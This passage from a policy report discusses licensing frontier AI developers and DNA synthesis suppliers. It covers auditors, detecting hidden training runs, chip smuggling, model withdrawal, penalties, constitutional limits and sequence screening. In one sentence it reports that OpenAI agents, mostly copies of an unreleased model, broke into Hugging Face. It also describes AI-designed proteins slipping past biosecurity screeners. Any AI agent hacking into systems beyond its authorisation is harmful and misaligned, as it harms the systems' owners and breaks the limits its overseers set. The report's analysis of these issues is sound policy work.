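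The auditor must show competence and have experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the state doesn't approve auditors in advance, and the developer chooses its own, so Bullock expects auditors to be lenient. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may ban note-taking and insist that the auditor read them on its premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets but make it harder to check the auditor's work later.

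The resulting report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. In ARI's terms, this is a test of compliance rather than adequacy. ARI also says that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's precautions to be adequate. That seems too strong a claim about the proposals, because the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

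California will regulate AI auditors under a law summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state must open a public register by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without joining it. Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not seek a job with a client during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from working for the client for a year afterwards, but the summary of the final law includes no such ban. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. The summary mentions no test of competence, so clients would learn little from the register about how good an auditor is.

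Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Under the statutory deadlines, Illinois developers will need auditors a year before California has to open its register.

### Paying examiners without making them dependent

ARI's blueprint has the most detailed plan for keeping private examiners independent. At first, government staff would do all the examining, because no healthy market of private examiners exists. Once the regulator certified that enough good ones were available for a particular danger, such as hacking, each developer would face two examinations for it, one by the government and one by an approved firm of the developer's choice. Later, the government could assign a private firm to do its examination. Only the government would judge whether a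 developer's precautions were adequate, and it would always carry out some examinations itself to keep its skills.

Two examiners make leniency easier to detect, because any marked difference between their findings would lead to a review. Developers would pay the examining firms through a fund run by the regulator rather than directly, but a firm would still need developers to choose it for part of its work. Beier and MacCarthy also want approved independent auditors, but would treat a model as approved if the government did not act on the audit within a set time, which would leave the auditor's judgement as the only check.

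ARI would also limit the share of revenue that a firm could earn from any one developer, and make firms rotate between clients. With only about five frontier companies, these rules could conflict. If the limit were 20%, a firm with no other income would need all five as clients, each paying the same amount, and would break the limit as soon as it had to give one up. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market, but a looser limit would leave firms more dependent on each client. A large accounting firm could easily meet a strict limit because most of its income comes from other work, but it would have to hire AI specialists, probably from the companies it would examine.

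## Enforcing an AI licence and holding developers to account

Unlicensed AI development would be easier to hide than an unlicensed airliner. A developer needs only a building full of chips, and the product is a file, whereas an airliner needs an airport and controllers would see it on radar. Premise 5 of the aviation argument, that the authority can enforce the rule, therefore depends on whether officials could find unlicensed work and what they could do about it.

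### Finding an unlicensed training run

The biggest data centres are easy to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how detection gets harder as sites have fewer H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One program for searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

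A site of 10,000 H100s, which is at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, could train a model that most proposals would cover. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or nearly ten months. Reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ would take one month. Each gain in efficiency makes the necessary site smaller.

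Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which inspectors could visit, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A government could also avoid these records by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

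A regulator that has found a data centre still has to work out what its chips are doing. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use pulses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter outside the operator's control could usually detect this pulse, and that hiding it made training much more expensive. But they tested the method only on simulated data, and other computing tasks can produce a similar pulse. A meter also can't show whether the model being trained is dangerous.

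Sales records can reveal smaller sites because few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through channels that left records.

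Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could check customers on the authority's behalf. Under the scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, these companies would verify each customer's identity, ask what the computing was for, keep logs, and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone without approval. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that few customers can afford a frontier training run, so the checks on each could be thorough. But a customer could use forged documents or split a run among several providers, each of which would see only a harmless share. A developer with its own data centres has no provider to check it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests making these developers keep the same records about themselves.

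Some violations, such as skipping a required test or falsifying its result, leave no trace outside the company, so officials would probably learn of them only from an audit or an employee. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased research model. California's SB 53, a disclosure law in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, though a small secret site would have fewer employees who might report a violation.

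### Leakage from the chip controls

Export licensing for AI chips provides the best available evidence of how people evade such a scheme. American companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers nevertheless moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s there by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total AI computing power. Public allegations cover almost 300,000, and Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling becomes public. Its central guess of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

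Trade statistics also suggest large leaks. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain part of the gap.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows how long enforcement can take. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. According to the official timeline in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. But a Malaysian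 subsidiary reportedly received large shipments for eight more months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the department's permission.

On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive American exports and rarely get one, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The listing came about two years after the investigation began, and only after a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had put the case on front pages. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. The government announced no charges against the company in its statement on the investigation, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor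 export violations*.

Diplomacy can also delay enforcement. The Korea Times cites a Reuters report that the administration held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. According to Lau and colleagues, the department had licensed nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped. A licensing scheme can therefore fail to keep chips out of China even if nobody breaks the law.

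Chinese companies could also rent the chips in other countries, which looked legal. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier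 reports the shipment.

A limit of 750 H100s is far below the size of data centre that satellites can reliably spot, so enforcement depends on paperwork. Suppliers must keep records of how data centres check their customers, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. An owner who hides behind a chain of companies could still pass these checks.

The smuggling figures are more discouraging for a worldwide licence than for a domestic one. Chips are small and valuable, and selling smuggled ones is legal in China. An American company would find it much harder to hide a frontier project in the United States, because it would need investors, hundreds of engineers and a grid connection. Premise 5 therefore holds fairly well for large domestic developers, but it is weak for anyone who can buy smuggled chips under a government that doesn't object.

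### Withdrawing a model

A developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos, so the authority doesn't need to trace individual users.

A regulator can't shut off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The FAA can ground an aircraft because the owner is on a register and needs airports and licensed mechanics, but someone who has downloaded a model needs only a computer to run it. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks somebody had put it on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests did not get rid of the copies.

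An authority could still order websites to remove an open-weight model and forbid cloud companies and businesses from running it. This would stop most casual and commercial use but hardly affect a criminal with a private copy. Users also modify and rename models, so a website can't find every version by looking for identical files.

Whether officials can withdraw a model should affect whether they approve its release. Suppose a flaw causes harm at a steady rate and officials discover it after two months. If the model is hosted, the harm stops then. If people can download the model and keep using it for three years, the harm lasts 18 times as long. The open release would then match the hosted one's expected harm only if the flaw were 18 times less likely. This calculation leaves out the benefits of open weights, which let independent researchers study a model closely and let defenders run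 it on private data without sending that data to anyone.

A regulator could let a developer offer a model only as a hosted service at first, and publish the model's weights after some months without serious incidents. Ordinary flaws would then show up while the developer could still withdraw the model. Examiners would still have to test separately, before publication, what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, because the hosted period would not reveal this.

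### Foreign developers and mutual recognition

An American authority could ban foreign developers from selling unlicensed models to Americans and enforce the ban through payment companies and app stores. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, and generally requires those based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. But a Chinese company that gives away an open-weight model may have no American sales to block or property to seize.

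A licensing requirement could also apply to a company wherever it operates. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that its chip controls already work this way. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence even if it is outside China. Without a similar rule, an American developer could avoid an AI licence by training its models through a subsidiary abroad.

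Aviation avoids much duplicate testing through mutual recognition. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. When the FAA approves a new design, European regulators usually check selected parts of its work instead of starting again, and the FAA does the same for European designs. This arrangement depends on regulators trusting each other's work. After the MAX crashes, the European agency carried out its own review of the corrected aircraft and cleared it about two months after the FAA did.

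For AI, recognition would save developers from repeating similar tests in every market and give small countries access to examiners they could not afford. Britain and the United States could plausibly start with hacking tests, since Britain's AISI already examines American models. But the authorities would have to agree on what to measure, and the American tests are classified. Recognition could also attract developers to the most lenient authority in the group, unless the others could inspect its work and stop accepting its approvals.

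Mutual recognition between the United States and China is much less likely, because neither would trust the other's assurances. Agreements between rivals would need independent verification, and proposals differ widely in how much they require. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a compute threshold, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the strictest and would require monitoring of any site with the computing power of 16 H100 chips. Satellites could not find a site that small, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants.

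### What a licence holder would answer for

A licence needs duties that an inspector can check. The simplest is to keep records of training runs, test results and decisions to release a model, in a form that nobody can alter without detection. Another is to report incidents by a deadline. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Narayan proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

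The FAA is lenient towards people who promptly report their own mistakes, which suggests that an AI regulator should punish concealment much more severely than honest errors. An AI developer that expected a fine for every report would be tempted to define "incident" narrowly.

Licences can also name the people responsible. An American airline must have qualified directors of safety, operations and maintenance, among other posts. British regulators approve each of a bank's most senior managers and can fine them for failures in their areas. An AI licence could require a named manager for model security and another for testing, each with the power to stop a release. This would make it harder to blame a failure on the company in general, but a manager whose job depends on the chief executive might not use the power to stop a release.

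Compulsory insurance of the kind Trout proposes could reinforce the licence. If the licence were valid only while the developer had cover, an insurer could stop a careless developer by cancelling the policy. The authority would have to decide how much cover to require. The FAA does this for each launch by estimating the largest likely loss, but the authority would have no comparable way to estimate it. The authority would also need a plan in case insurers left the whole market after one disaster, which could stop careful developers too.

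Victims would still need a right to sue for losses above the insurance. A licence should not be a complete defence, because the developer will usually know more than the examiner did. According to Crowell & Moring, two current bills, Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, would let people sue both the operators and the developers of AI agents that hack.

The penalties in current laws and proposals range from amounts a large developer would barely notice to the end of the company.

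| Law or proposal | Financial penalty | Other sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Up to $1 million per violation | None against the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None against the model |
| EU AI Act, in force | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restriction or withdrawal of the model |
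| US export control law, in force | Criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation, besides civil penalties | Up to 20 years in prison, loss of export rights |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 bill | At least $1 million a day | Release without taking part is unlawful |
| Human Control Over AI Act, planned by Khanna | Not yet known | Criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards |
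| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 bill | Not given in the sponsors' summary | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution of the company |

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

*G* < *d* × *F*

where *G* is what the company gains from the violation, *d* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the fine. Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by releasing a model three months early. Everyone would notice if it had no licence, so *d* is close to 1 and the fine must exceed $2 billion. If the developer instead secretly skipped a test and had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion. The EU's limit for a company with a turnover of $60 billion would be $1.8 billion, which falls slightly short in the first case and far short in the second. The American state fines are too small to matter in either.

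Losing the licence would hurt a developer much more, but the threat may not be credible, because hospitals, banks and government offices may depend on a large developer's models and officials would hesitate to cut them off. The authority could more easily suspend one model or refuse permission for the next training run, as the FAA stopped Boeing from raising its production rate without grounding every 737.

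The threat of prison gives individuals a personal reason to comply. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, compares the 20-year maximum in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Strohm and Shepard report in *Two Chinese nationals held in US for smuggling Nvidia AI chips* that chip smugglers already face up to 20 years. But prosecutors must usually prove that a particular person knew about the wrongdoing, which is hard when hundreds of people worked on a product. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, federal prosecutors charged only one individual, a former Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Requiring named managers to certify test results would make the evidence clearer, because lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

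### Authority from Congress

An American agency can require a licence only if a statute gives it the power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A general licence for AI developers would therefore almost certainly need a new act of Congress.

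The November rule on renting chips may test these limits, as the June order against Anthropic would have if it had stayed in force. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department itself had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved in January but which has not become law. The department now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited many of these rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules this claim, because companies had relied on the opposite understanding for years. The department has a stronger argument for the part of the November rule that covers shipments, since the chips are plainly exports.

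### Whether publishing a model is speech

Even Congress can't override the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Its protection is strongest against prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. Requiring a licence to publish an open-weight model might be a prior restraint.

People who consider publishing a model to be speech can cite disputes over encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers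 likewise publish models so that others can study and build on them. Models also produce text, which users may have their own right to receive.

The opposing argument is that a model's parameters are a machine, because nobody can read billions of them and learn what the developer thinks, as programmers can read source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Under this approach, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and may not restrict much more speech than necessary. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

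The Supreme Court has not decided the question. A rule aimed at a model's ability to break into computers would probably have a better chance in court than one aimed at its political answers. Instructions for making a pathogen are harder to classify, because the information itself is dangerous. The federal government has also avoided the question. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule required export licences for the parameters of the most advanced models, but it covered only closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The November 2026 rule repealed the Biden rule.

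The constitutional objection to licensing is strongest for open-weight releases, where approval beforehand matters most because withdrawing a model after release doesn't work. A licence to train a model or sell access to it looks more like ordinary business regulation, although the Supreme Court has struck down burdens on the tools of publishing, including, in 1983, a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper.

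Congress could reduce the risk through its choice of procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and face prompt review by a judge. Anthropic's draft bill comes close to this, because officials would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model. A rule that kept every open-weight model unpublished until an agency reviewed it, with no deadline for the review, would be much harder to defend.

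## Licensing DNA synthesis companies and machines

In 2004 George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, proposed that the United States license DNA synthesizers and the chemicals they use. He also wanted licences for the rest of the supply chain, including the companies that sell finished DNA and the software customers use to design and order it. He thought the government could build on its rules for controlled drugs and dangerous pathogens, and that there were few enough suppliers at the time to supervise. *The Coming Wave* proposes licensing only the producers.

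Congress never took up Church's plan. Over the next two decades, officials mostly asked the companies that sell DNA to check their customers and orders, and paid little attention to the machines until the 2020s.

### Registering or licensing the machines

Three years after Church's proposal, Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues (2007) described three ways to control DNA synthesizers in *Synthetic Genomics*. The government could make owners register their machines. It could instead require a licence, which it could refuse to grant. Or it could require a licence and make owners show it whenever they bought chemicals or had the machine serviced.

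Garfinkel and colleagues expected that registering or licensing the owners of DNA synthesis machines would improve security only slightly. The smallest machines were the size of a microwave oven, manufacturers had already made tens of thousands, and an undeclared one would show few outward signs. Either rule would still let the police prosecute the owner of any undeclared machine they found, without having to prove what it was for.

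Garfinkel and colleagues worried more about declared machines, because a student or employee with access to one could misuse it, and neither the owner nor an inspector could watch closely enough to notice. They also saw little reason to prefer a licence to a register unless the authority could refuse people based on what it knew about them.

Controls on chemicals would make an unlicensed machine harder to run, but a laboratory might use only a few grams a year, while drug companies buy thousands of kilograms of the same chemicals. If a drug company's records of 5,000 kilograms were accurate to within 0.1%, up to 5 kilograms could go missing without the authority noticing, which is more than most laboratories would ever need. The authority would have to supervise the whole drug industry closely to control a tiny part of the trade.

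Garfinkel and colleagues recommended none of these options. The campaign organisation ETC Group objected that rules for synthetic biology "must not be set by the synthetic biologists themselves". The complaint had some basis, because two of the four lead authors worked at the J. Craig Venter Institute, which was trying to build synthetic genomes. But the authors' doubts about licensing machines rest mainly on how small and common the machines were, which outsiders could check.

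### How a supplier checks an order

Much of the industry adopted screening at the point of sale. The supplier first confirms the customer's identity and looks for signs of a genuine use for the DNA, such as a post at a university that does this kind of research. Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences of concern, which contribute to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to cause harm. Most orders match nothing, and the supplier fills them.

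If there is a match, an expert examines it and may ask the customer or the customer's institution what the DNA is for. A group developing a vaccine, for example, often has a good reason to order part of a viral gene. The supplier then fills the order, delays it until it gets an answer, or refuses it.

The expert's time is a large part of the cost because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders a year, one of which is dangerous, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Experts would have to examine about 10,000 orders to find the dangerous one. At half an hour each, that would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs. Software that wrongly flagged 0.1% would cut this to 500 hours.

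Speed also matters to customers. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), from the American research consortium EBRC, reports that suppliers in many parts of the world can deliver short strands within 24 hours and gene-length DNA in about a week. If a government office had to approve every order, approval could easily take longer than synthesis. Any practical scheme therefore lets suppliers decide on most orders, much as the FAA leaves most design checks to the manufacturer's employees.

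For years, DNA synthesis companies did not have to screen orders. *Next steps for access to safe, secure DNA synthesis* (2019) describes how several companies spent a decade developing common practices, drawing on guidance from the US government. Gammack, who heads a DNA company that follows these practices, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a company that skips it may win the business. He wants the government to make screening compulsory.

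In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, which Suleyman runs, signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping. The leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies already screen, so they would gain from a rule that imposed the same costs on their cheaper rivals, but the rule would protect people only if it also covered companies that don't yet screen.

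### When the buyer owns the machine

A DNA synthesis company can review a customer's order and refuse to fill it. With a benchtop synthesizer, users make DNA in their own laboratory, and the machine's manufacturer may never see the sequences they enter. The laboratory may also have no procedure for checking those sequences itself.

Benchtop DNA synthesizers have advantages. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that scientists used one to develop COVID-19 tests and that making DNA on site could greatly speed up research. Some companies also want to keep their sequences secret from outside suppliers.

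For *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023), Carter, Yassif and Isaac interviewed more than 30 experts about what the machines could do. Machines on sale at the time could reliably make strands of up to 200 bases (letters of genetic code), but Carter and colleagues thought new models would very likely produce double-stranded DNA of 5,000 to 7,000 base pairs within two to five years. Only a few viruses have genomes that short, but longer DNA would still make misuse easier, so Carter and colleagues wanted governments to regulate the machines before they improved.

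The main remedy is to build screening into the machine. Nouri and Chyba, in *Proliferation-resistant biotechnology*, suggested early on that automation would make such safeguards more effective. In Carter and colleagues' preferred version, the machine sends each sequence to its manufacturer for screening before synthesizing it. The manufacturer also checks buyers before the sale and keeps verifying users afterwards.

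Users disagree about this. In public comments collected by HHS (2022), the US health department, a federal employee called for compulsory logs and user identification. A commenter with three decades of experience in biosecurity and defence called an internet connection for screening impractical and a danger to computer security. A company with valuable designs may be as worried about a leak as the government is about misuse. A machine could instead carry its own screening software, but the software's database would go out of date, and the owner would have more opportunity to tamper with it.

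A licence could attach to any link in the chain, and each choice leaves a different gap.

| The licence attaches to | What the holder would have to do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier or manufacturer | Check customers and screen orders | Foreign companies outside the law's reach |
| The machine's design | Show that it refuses any job a screener has not authorised | Machines sold before the rule |
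| The owner | Pass a background check and account for the machine | Other people who can use it |
| The chemicals | Show a licence to buy them | The drug industry's much larger purchases |
| The order | Get consent for each sequence | Delay, unless the check is automatic |

Licensing a synthesizer's design comes closest to the FAA's type certificate, because the authority tests one model and the result applies to every copy. But the authority would also have to test whether the screening withstands an owner's attempts to disable it, since a criminal would want to do so. Aircraft certification mostly doesn't test for this, because an airliner's owner wants its safety systems to work.

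### A licence that already works in biology

American law requires a laboratory to register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it may hold certain pathogens or toxins, so the registration is in effect a licence. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* explains that the Agriculture Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run the program together. They inspect laboratories and investigate possible violations, and the FBI runs a security check on everyone who works with the listed agents. Holding a listed agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

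Garfinkel and colleagues report that by 2007, early in the program, the CDC had received requests to approve 14,724 people, of whom the government refused 107, or about 0.7%. The grounds for refusal include felony convictions and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. Officials refused only one person for suspected involvement with a terrorist organisation.

These figures don't measure how many attacks the program prevented. It may have deterred people who never applied, but nobody can count them. A background check is also weak against someone with no record. The FBI concluded that a scientist with authorised access at an Army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

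The program covers some synthetic DNA, including complete genomes that could produce listed viruses. American exporters also need a licence to send certain genetic sequences abroad. But HHS (2023) warned in its guidance for suppliers that people could also misuse synthetic DNA in ways that don't involve the regulated pathogens and toxins.

ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked for clearer authority from Congress to regulate synthesis, including benchtop machines, and named the laws behind the Select Agent Program as one possible basis. Owners of synthesizers would be much harder to supervise than the program's licence holders. The program has recently overseen fewer than 300 organisations, whereas manufacturers had made tens of thousands of synthesizers by 2007. Inspecting every owner as thoroughly would take a far larger agency. Because most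 users have no interest in pathogens, nearly all the visits would be to laboratories doing harmless work.

### American rules in December 2026

The United States has slowly moved from voluntary screening guidance to funding requirements. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government issued the guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI then made screening a condition of federal research funding. The resulting framework, dated April 2024 in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, allowed scientists with federal life sciences grants to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that followed it.

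On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the security organisation that also published the study by Carter and colleagues, reports that the replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The new policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

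Recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years, and run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) through an approved screener. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will approve the screeners and use mock attacks to test both screeners and suppliers. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely certified their own compliance.

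The new policy is also stricter on benchtop machines, which must themselves block any job that an approved screener has not authorised. They may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions verified by NIST. Screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

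This policy is certification backed by the government's buying power. A company without the certificate can still lawfully sell to private firms and individuals, so the certificate is not a licence. It may feel like one to a supplier that depends on university orders, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to apply. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal grant, and so could buy from an uncertified supplier.

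*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in Science, says biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise. Drew Endy of Stanford, who co-wrote the 2007 study, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but pointed out that NIST has much to do in a short time without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thinks some key terms are vague, and he hopes suppliers will extend screening to all their customers.

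Two bills would make screening mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, supports it. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says the Senate bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to make suppliers screen orders and customers, and would give NIST a place to test new biosecurity tools. The House has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills early in the next Congress and cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers that sells to American or foreign customers.

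According to Mondaq, the Senate bill would impose duties on suppliers but would not require them to get permission before trading. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that compulsory screening would help American companies because suppliers that refused would lose access to the world's largest market. If an authority could exclude suppliers for failing NIST's tests, the system would be close to licensing.

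### What counts as dangerous DNA

Any screening rule needs a criterion for which sequences it covers, and the simplest is length. The policy of November 2026 covers orders of 50 or more nucleotides. Carter and colleagues had suggested regulating synthesis machines that can accurately make 200 or more base pairs.

Lowering the length limit catches more dangerous sequences, but it also produces more doubtful matches. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives, and a short piece often gives too little context to tell which organism it came from. Matches by pure chance are very unlikely at 50 letters, since there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences. Esvelt thinks the 50-nucleotide limit still leaves a gap. Closing it completely would mean screening the very short strands that laboratories order in bulk for routine tests.

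Lists of dangerous pathogens are an imperfect guide to which DNA sequences are dangerous. Much of a dangerous virus's genetic code has functions that harmless viruses also need, and some genes from unlisted organisms can do harm. The 2024 framework was therefore meant to extend screening beyond the lists. According to a guide to it by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers should try to screen for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if it doesn't come from a regulated organism.

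That broader definition was due to apply from 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to apply the definition. In November the new policy made NIST responsible for maintaining the list of sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. Garfinkel and colleagues had predicted in 2007 that software would eventually need to recognise how a sequence causes harm, because scientists would learn to modify pathogens in ways that simple matching could miss.

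AI has made that prediction urgent. In October 2025, Science published a Microsoft-led study by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues that tested screening software on AI-designed versions of proteins of concern. The programs missed many of the designs. After their makers updated them, the programs caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The improvement was encouraging, but it required cooperation between Microsoft and the software's makers, and designs will keep changing.

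In an earlier test of suppliers, MIT researchers ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies with the FBI's approval, and 36 filled the order. Screening was voluntary at the time, so the result partly shows that industry standards guarantee little when nobody checks compliance.

DNA screening is easier to test than an AI model. An examiner can send a screener thousands of sequences that experts have already classified, then count how many dangerous ones it misses and how many harmless ones it flags. Premise 4 of the aviation argument therefore holds fairly well for screeners. It holds less well when the sequences are newly designed, because the examiner can't be certain which of them are dangerous.

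Publishing the list would help attackers as well as honest suppliers. The government's hacking tests for AI models raise the same problem. One solution is for NIST to approve screening programs that contain the full list but show suppliers only whether an order needs attention. Customers who think a program wrongly blocked their order would need somewhere to appeal.

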